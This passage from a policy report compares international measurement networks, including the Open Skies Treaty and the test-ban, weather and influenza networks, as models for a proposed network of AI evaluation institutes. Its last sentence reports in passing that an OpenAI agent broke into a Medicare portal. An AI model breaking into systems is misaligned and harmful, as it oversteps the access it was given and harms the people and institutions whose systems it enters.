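| How others check results | Comparison with forecasts and nearby stations | Digital signatures, many stations per event | Specialist centres retest samples | Key comparisons and peer review | Monitors on board, sealed film, a copy for each side | Joint exercises, with no published measure of agreement |
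| Who pays | Each country, plus a voluntary fund for poor ones | Members, through compulsory contributions | Governments, WHO and companies | Each institute, plus members' dues to BIPM | The states involved in each flight | Each institute |
| Legal basis | Treaty | Treaty not yet in force | WHO framework and contracts | Treaty, plus a non-binding arrangement | Treaty | Non-binding statement |
| When a major member withheld data or left | Exchange largely stopped in both world wars | Russian stations fell silent in 2019, but Russia stayed | Indonesia won new rules; the United States left WHO but still helps choose strains | No major power has left | The United States and Russia left, closing their territory to flights | The American centre stopped publishing assessments |

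### The Open Skies Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed in July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow refused because it saw the plan as a cover for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating the following year. They signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002 and eventually had 34 parties, including Canada and Russia.

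The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) set detailed rules for the flights. Each state had to accept a certain number of flights a year, and any two states could fly over each other equally often. A state had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived. The host could put its own monitors on the visitors' aircraft or insist that the visitors use one of the host's aircraft. It could not close any area to them, except a strip within ten kilometres of a border with a country outside the treaty.

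All members had the right to help certify the cameras, which had to be models that any of them could buy. The cameras could distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart but no closer. Since an aircraft sees more detail as it descends, each camera needed a minimum height. If tests showed that a camera could distinguish objects 20 centimetres apart from 2,000 metres, for example, the aircraft would have to stay above:

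2,000 × 30 / 20 = 3,000 metres

The camera covers opened only from outside the aircraft, so the crew couldn't take pictures on the way in or out. After the flight, the crew sealed the film in front of both sides, and officials from the other side could watch technicians develop it. The visitors and the host each received a copy. Any other member could order one and, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2021), paid only what it cost to produce. A small country with no satellites could therefore study the same pictures as the United States.

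Members of the Open Skies Treaty carried out more than 1,500 flights. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to Woolf of the Congressional Research Service in *The Open Skies Treaty*. But disputes accumulated. *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, by Davis, describes the main ones. From 2010 Russia refused flights near Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states and therefore treated as outside the treaty. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The United States later restricted Russian flights over Hawaii.

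The Open Skies Treaty's commission made decisions by consensus. In 2018 a dispute between Georgia and Russia prevented members from agreeing on that year's flight quotas, so no regular flights took place. Flights resumed in 2019.

In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. It accused Russia of violations and said satellites could supply the same images faster and more cheaply, according to TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty*. Davis reports that the violations were real and annoyed other members, but that none of them thought the treaty was in danger. In February 2020 Russia had even allowed a 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad. The satellite argument was probably more important, because it would have applied even if Russia had followed every rule.

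The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. In principle this favoured Russia, whose aircraft could still photograph American bases in Europe while American aircraft could no longer fly over Russia. But the United States' allies could share their pictures of Russia with it. Russia demanded written promises that they would not do this and would not close American bases to Russian flights. Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that on 22 December Russia gave them until the end of the year to accept. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. In May 2021 the Biden administration said it would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December that year.

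The remaining 32 members could no longer observe Russia and Belarus, the two countries they most wanted to watch or reassure. Almost a third of all flights had gone over those two countries, and NATO members do not fly over one another. The treaty is still in use, although Bosnia and Herzegovina, where two flights were planned for 2026, is a much less important place to observe than Russia. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* (2026) reports that Germany planned a flight there for May, and RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026) reports that Romania planned another for September.

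### How often international organisations die

Looking mainly at networks that survived can make any common feature seem like a cause of success. Suppose 60 of 100 networks survived, and 54 of the survivors and 36 of the failures kept their instruments under national control. Then 90% of the survivors had this feature, but it made no difference to survival, because the survival rate was 60% both with it (54 of 90) and without it (6 of 10).

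The best available correction comes from *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018), which tracked 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within 20 years. The average leaves out the organisations that still existed in 2015, so it is not a life expectancy.

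States formally dissolved 58 of the defunct organisations, let 48 lapse and replaced 61 with successors. Terminations were most common around the world wars and rose again when the Cold War ended.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a statistical model to compare the risk of death for different types of organisation. In this kind of model, a coefficient b multiplies the risk by e^b. With economic organisations as the baseline, the results for the other two relevant types are:

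Technical and scientific organisations: e^(−0.507) = 0.60

The same, counting only deaths without a successor or merger: e^(−0.754) = 0.47

Security organisations, also without a successor or merger: e^(0.581) = 1.79

Technical organisations had about a 40% lower risk of ending than similar economic ones, and states often replaced those that did end. Security organisations had an almost 80% higher risk of ending without a successor. The five networks fit this pattern well. Open Skies was openly about security, while the weather and metrology networks are technical. The test-ban network has a security purpose, but its daily work is technical. An AI network would belong to the safer group only while governments treated it as a scientific project.

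The First World War is a useful test because it hit every organisation at once. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 did not survive the war and its aftermath. Those 16 included only two of the 19 technical organisations but six of the ten economic ones. BIPM, the metrologists' bureau, survived. One of the two technical organisations that failed was a secretariat that had tried since 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. It was young, had only nine members and ran out of money during the war.

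Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also concludes that a large, open membership helps an organisation survive. The raw figures support this, since 28% of global organisations had died compared with 41% of regional ones. But in her statistical model, which controls for region and size, restricted membership appears to reduce the risk of death. The categories overlap heavily, and successful organisations attract more members, so her conclusion about membership is less secure than the one about technical work.

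Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52% were functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were "zombies", which still existed but did little. Organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented staff and make policy independently. In a more recent policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones. For NAAIMES, the number of joint tests would be a better measure of activity than the number of meetings.

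*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that organisations tend to survive the departure of a dominant regional power. Many of those powers later return, often after reforms. Open Skies is consistent with this finding, since it lost only two of 34 members and still exists. But the number of members lost does not reflect how much of the useful measurement was lost with them.

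These studies also cover a different kind of body from NAAIMES. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni includes only organisations with a permanent secretariat or headquarters and a regular budget. NAAIMES has no known secretariat or shared budget, so the survival rates she found may overstate its chances of lasting.

### What members gain, and what they could get elsewhere

Members have a reason to stay in a network when they gain from its pooled data, and weather services are the clearest example. But the exchange of weather observations largely stopped in 1914 and 1939, even though the services had just as much to gain from it, because the observations would also have helped the enemy.

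What matters is how much better off a member is inside the network than outside it:

Net gain = value of the pooled data − value of the best alternative − cost of membership

In an invented example, pooled aerial images are worth 10 points a year to every member, and membership costs 3. A state without satellites could get images worth 1 point elsewhere, so its net gain from membership is 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. A state with excellent satellites could get images worth 9 points without the pool, so its net gain is −2 and it has a reason to leave. The United States was probably in a similar position in Open Skies.

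The political scientist Robert Keohane offered a reason in *After Hegemony* (1984) why many members stay even when their original motives weaken. He argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so states keep them as long as the information they get is worth more than the upkeep. This explains a good deal about the test-ban network, whose existing stations nobody could quickly replace. Russia finished its last station just after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty, and the United States helps to pay for the network although it has never ratified the treaty.

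Keohane's main critics are realists such as John Mearsheimer, who argued in the 1990s that institutions mostly reflect the interests of powerful states and have little influence of their own. Open Skies supports the realists, because the United States and Russia left even though the rules, aircraft and experts were in place and most members wanted to continue. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures also show that states often replaced old institutions, which weakens the idea that they nearly always prefer to reform them. Keohane seems right about networks that give members data they cannot get elsewhere, but the realists seem right when the strongest members have other sources for the data.

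### Who holds the instruments and who checks them

National control of instruments made it easier for rivals to cooperate, as in the World Weather Watch, but it also lets a host disconnect its stations, as Russia apparently did in 2019. It is therefore better at getting states to join than at ensuring they keep sharing data. Some networks have succeeded without it, as when metrologists relied for more than a century on a single kilogram in a vault near Paris.

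Cross-checks make up for some of this weakness, and the metrologists' key comparisons are the best example. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, explained in *Governing the Commons* (1990) why checks by participants can work well. In Alanya, a Turkish fishing town, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. Anyone who took the wrong spot immediately met the person entitled to it, so the fishers needed no inspectors. Weather centres also check one another's readings as part of making a forecast.

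Arun Agrawal (2001) objected that research on shared resources, including Ostrom's, concentrated on small communities and paid too little attention to outside forces such as markets and states. He also counted more than 30 conditions that researchers had linked to success, far too many to test with a modest number of cases. This comparison also has too few cases, because seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways and there are only five established networks to compare.

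The Open Skies treaty is the clearest case against relying on cross-checks, which can settle whether a measurement is correct but not whether a state should allow it. The treaty had jointly certified cameras, monitors from both sides and matching copies of the film. Its members hardly ever argued about what the pictures showed, but they did argue about where the aircraft could fly.

### Technical trials before politics

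The seismologists who designed the test-ban network ran three large trials before governments agreed on the treaty. Soviet and American seismologists agreed on data formats and stations years before their governments agreed to stop testing. This fits Peter Haas's (1992) theory of epistemic communities, groups of experts from different countries who share an understanding of a problem and of what counts as evidence. Haas argued that governments turn to these groups when they are unsure what to do, and that the experts can then bring the governments' positions closer together.

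In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin challenged the idea that experts' knowledge leads governments to agree. She described how political actors in the ozone negotiations selected and framed scientific findings to suit their positions. The 1963 dispute over inspections supports her argument, since seismology could not settle how many inspections were enough.

A measurement network can last without trials before states commit to it. States signed the Metre Convention in 1875, and its members adopted the new international metre and kilogram only in 1889. This order worked because governments already wanted common units and had little to fear from sharing them. Trials are more valuable when governments distrust each other, as they do over AI, because governments can see what a monitoring system would reveal before they have to accept it.

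### Money, secrets and vetoes

Compulsory contributions gave the CTBTO roughly USD 117 million in 2025, while voluntary pledges to the fund for weather stations in poor countries have averaged about USD 40 million a year. The two do different jobs, so the totals do not prove that compulsory funding raises more. But the CTBTO can plan further ahead, while the weather fund has had to delay helping countries that asked for it.

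Most weather stations have never depended on international contributions, because governments fund them to serve their own citizens. Compulsory funding matters most for things no member would pay for alone, such as a data centre or stations in countries that can't afford them.

Measurement networks tend to write rules for sensitive data after a dispute. Weather services agreed to separate essential from additional data once companies began to compete with them, and WHO members wrote contracts for virus samples after Indonesia stopped sending them. The influenza network had by then worked for more than half a century without those contracts, which suggests they weren't necessary from the start. They became necessary when countries realised how valuable their samples were. AI test results are already valuable, so a new network can't expect to work for that long without similar rules.

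The rules also need to cover members that leave. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to use the images only for the treaty's purposes, but this did not reassure Russia after the United States left and its allies stayed. An AI network would have the same problem if a government left but kept close intelligence ties with the remaining members.

A network is safer if no single member can stop the measurements. Stations outside North Korea detected its nuclear tests without its cooperation, and when Russian stations stopped sending data, the rest of the network kept working. In Open Skies, a dispute between two members stopped all regular flights for a year, and each large member could later end observation of its own territory.

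But this condition is not necessary for survival. The influenza network continued even though Indonesia could withhold its own samples, but with a serious gap. Survival is a low standard, because a network can keep running without the country that matters most. For frontier AI, the most useful conditions are probably that the strongest members gain something they can't get alone and that the rest can keep measuring if one member refuses. These two conditions also best explain what happened to Open Skies.

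### How AI differs from weather, earthquakes and viruses

Unlike the atmosphere, frontier models and most of the computers that train them belong to companies, so a government institute needs either a company's permission or a law to gain access. One compromise is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Several company leaders called for this in September 2026, and more than 100 researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to admit several organisations and let them disclose disagreements.

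Monitors on Open Skies flights had a role similar to that of evaluators embedded in AI companies, but their own governments employed them and a treaty gave them the right to be on board. Embedded evaluators would need comparable protection if a company could end their access after an unwelcome result.

AI models can also change because of the measurement, since a developer can train a model on a published test. Earthquakes do not become harder to detect when scientists publish their methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American testing centre. Max Fenkell, Scale's policy chief, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they score higher on them than their real ability justifies. Scale therefore kept the test data private.

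A test that must stay secret is harder to share, because a leak from one institute can spoil it for all of them. A network could link its members' results through a small set of common questions and let each member keep a larger private set.

In this respect AI is closer to nuclear testing and Open Skies, where states also had reasons to hide what they were doing. A state can try to muffle an underground explosion, and 72 hours' notice gave an Open Skies host time to cover equipment. The designers of those systems expected participants to try to deceive one another. An AI network modelled only on weather services would rely too heavily on participants' honesty.

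Test results for AI also have commercial and military value. A poor result can hurt a company before a product launch. If governments come to see frontier AI as decisive in a conflict, they may stop exchanging results, as weather services did in wartime, when they most need to know what other countries' systems can do.

Finally, only a few states host most of the leading AI companies and data centres. Every country has weather to measure, and a dangerous virus can appear almost anywhere, but either the United States or China could remove a large part of frontier AI from a shared network by withdrawing. The American government has even more leverage over AI testing than Indonesia had over the influenza network, and less to ask for in return, so concessions like those Indonesia won may not persuade it to take part.

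### Which conditions AI arrangements meet

| Condition | Met at the end of 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Members gain from pooled data | Partly | Small institutes gain methods and experience; the United States gains least |
| Instruments stay in national hands | Partly | Institutes run their own tests but need companies' models |
| Results can be cross-checked | Partly | Possible for models with published weights, rarely for unreleased ones |
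| Technical trials come before political agreement | Yes, at an early stage | Three joint testing exercises and small experiments on chips |
| Funding is compulsory | No | Each institute depends on its own government |
| Sensitive data have agreed rules | No | Only a few allies have agreements with one another |
| No single member can stop the measurement | No | Washington reportedly interrupted British access with a request |

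The Paris call of November 2026 changes little in this table. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power. According to Libnanews, the call's planned public directory would hold only results that are not sensitive. This is a first step towards separating open data from restricted data, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as sensitive, and companies should not decide this alone.

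Funding is the easiest gap to close. If each of the ten NAAIMES members contributed USD 1 million a year, the network would receive as much annually as the American centre does. The money could pay for a permanent secretariat, secure computers for sharing results and staff for members with small institutes.

The members could also strengthen cross-checks by running a proper key comparison on a model whose weights are public, which would require nothing from companies. The United States would gain too, since CAISI could discover errors in its own methods.

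Dependence on the US government will be much harder to reduce. Other governments could require developers to submit a model to a local institute before selling it in their markets, which would give them some leverage. The European Union is large enough to attempt this, but Kenya or Singapore would probably need to act with others. A company might respond by releasing the model later in those countries, or not at all. The rule would also not cover models that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.
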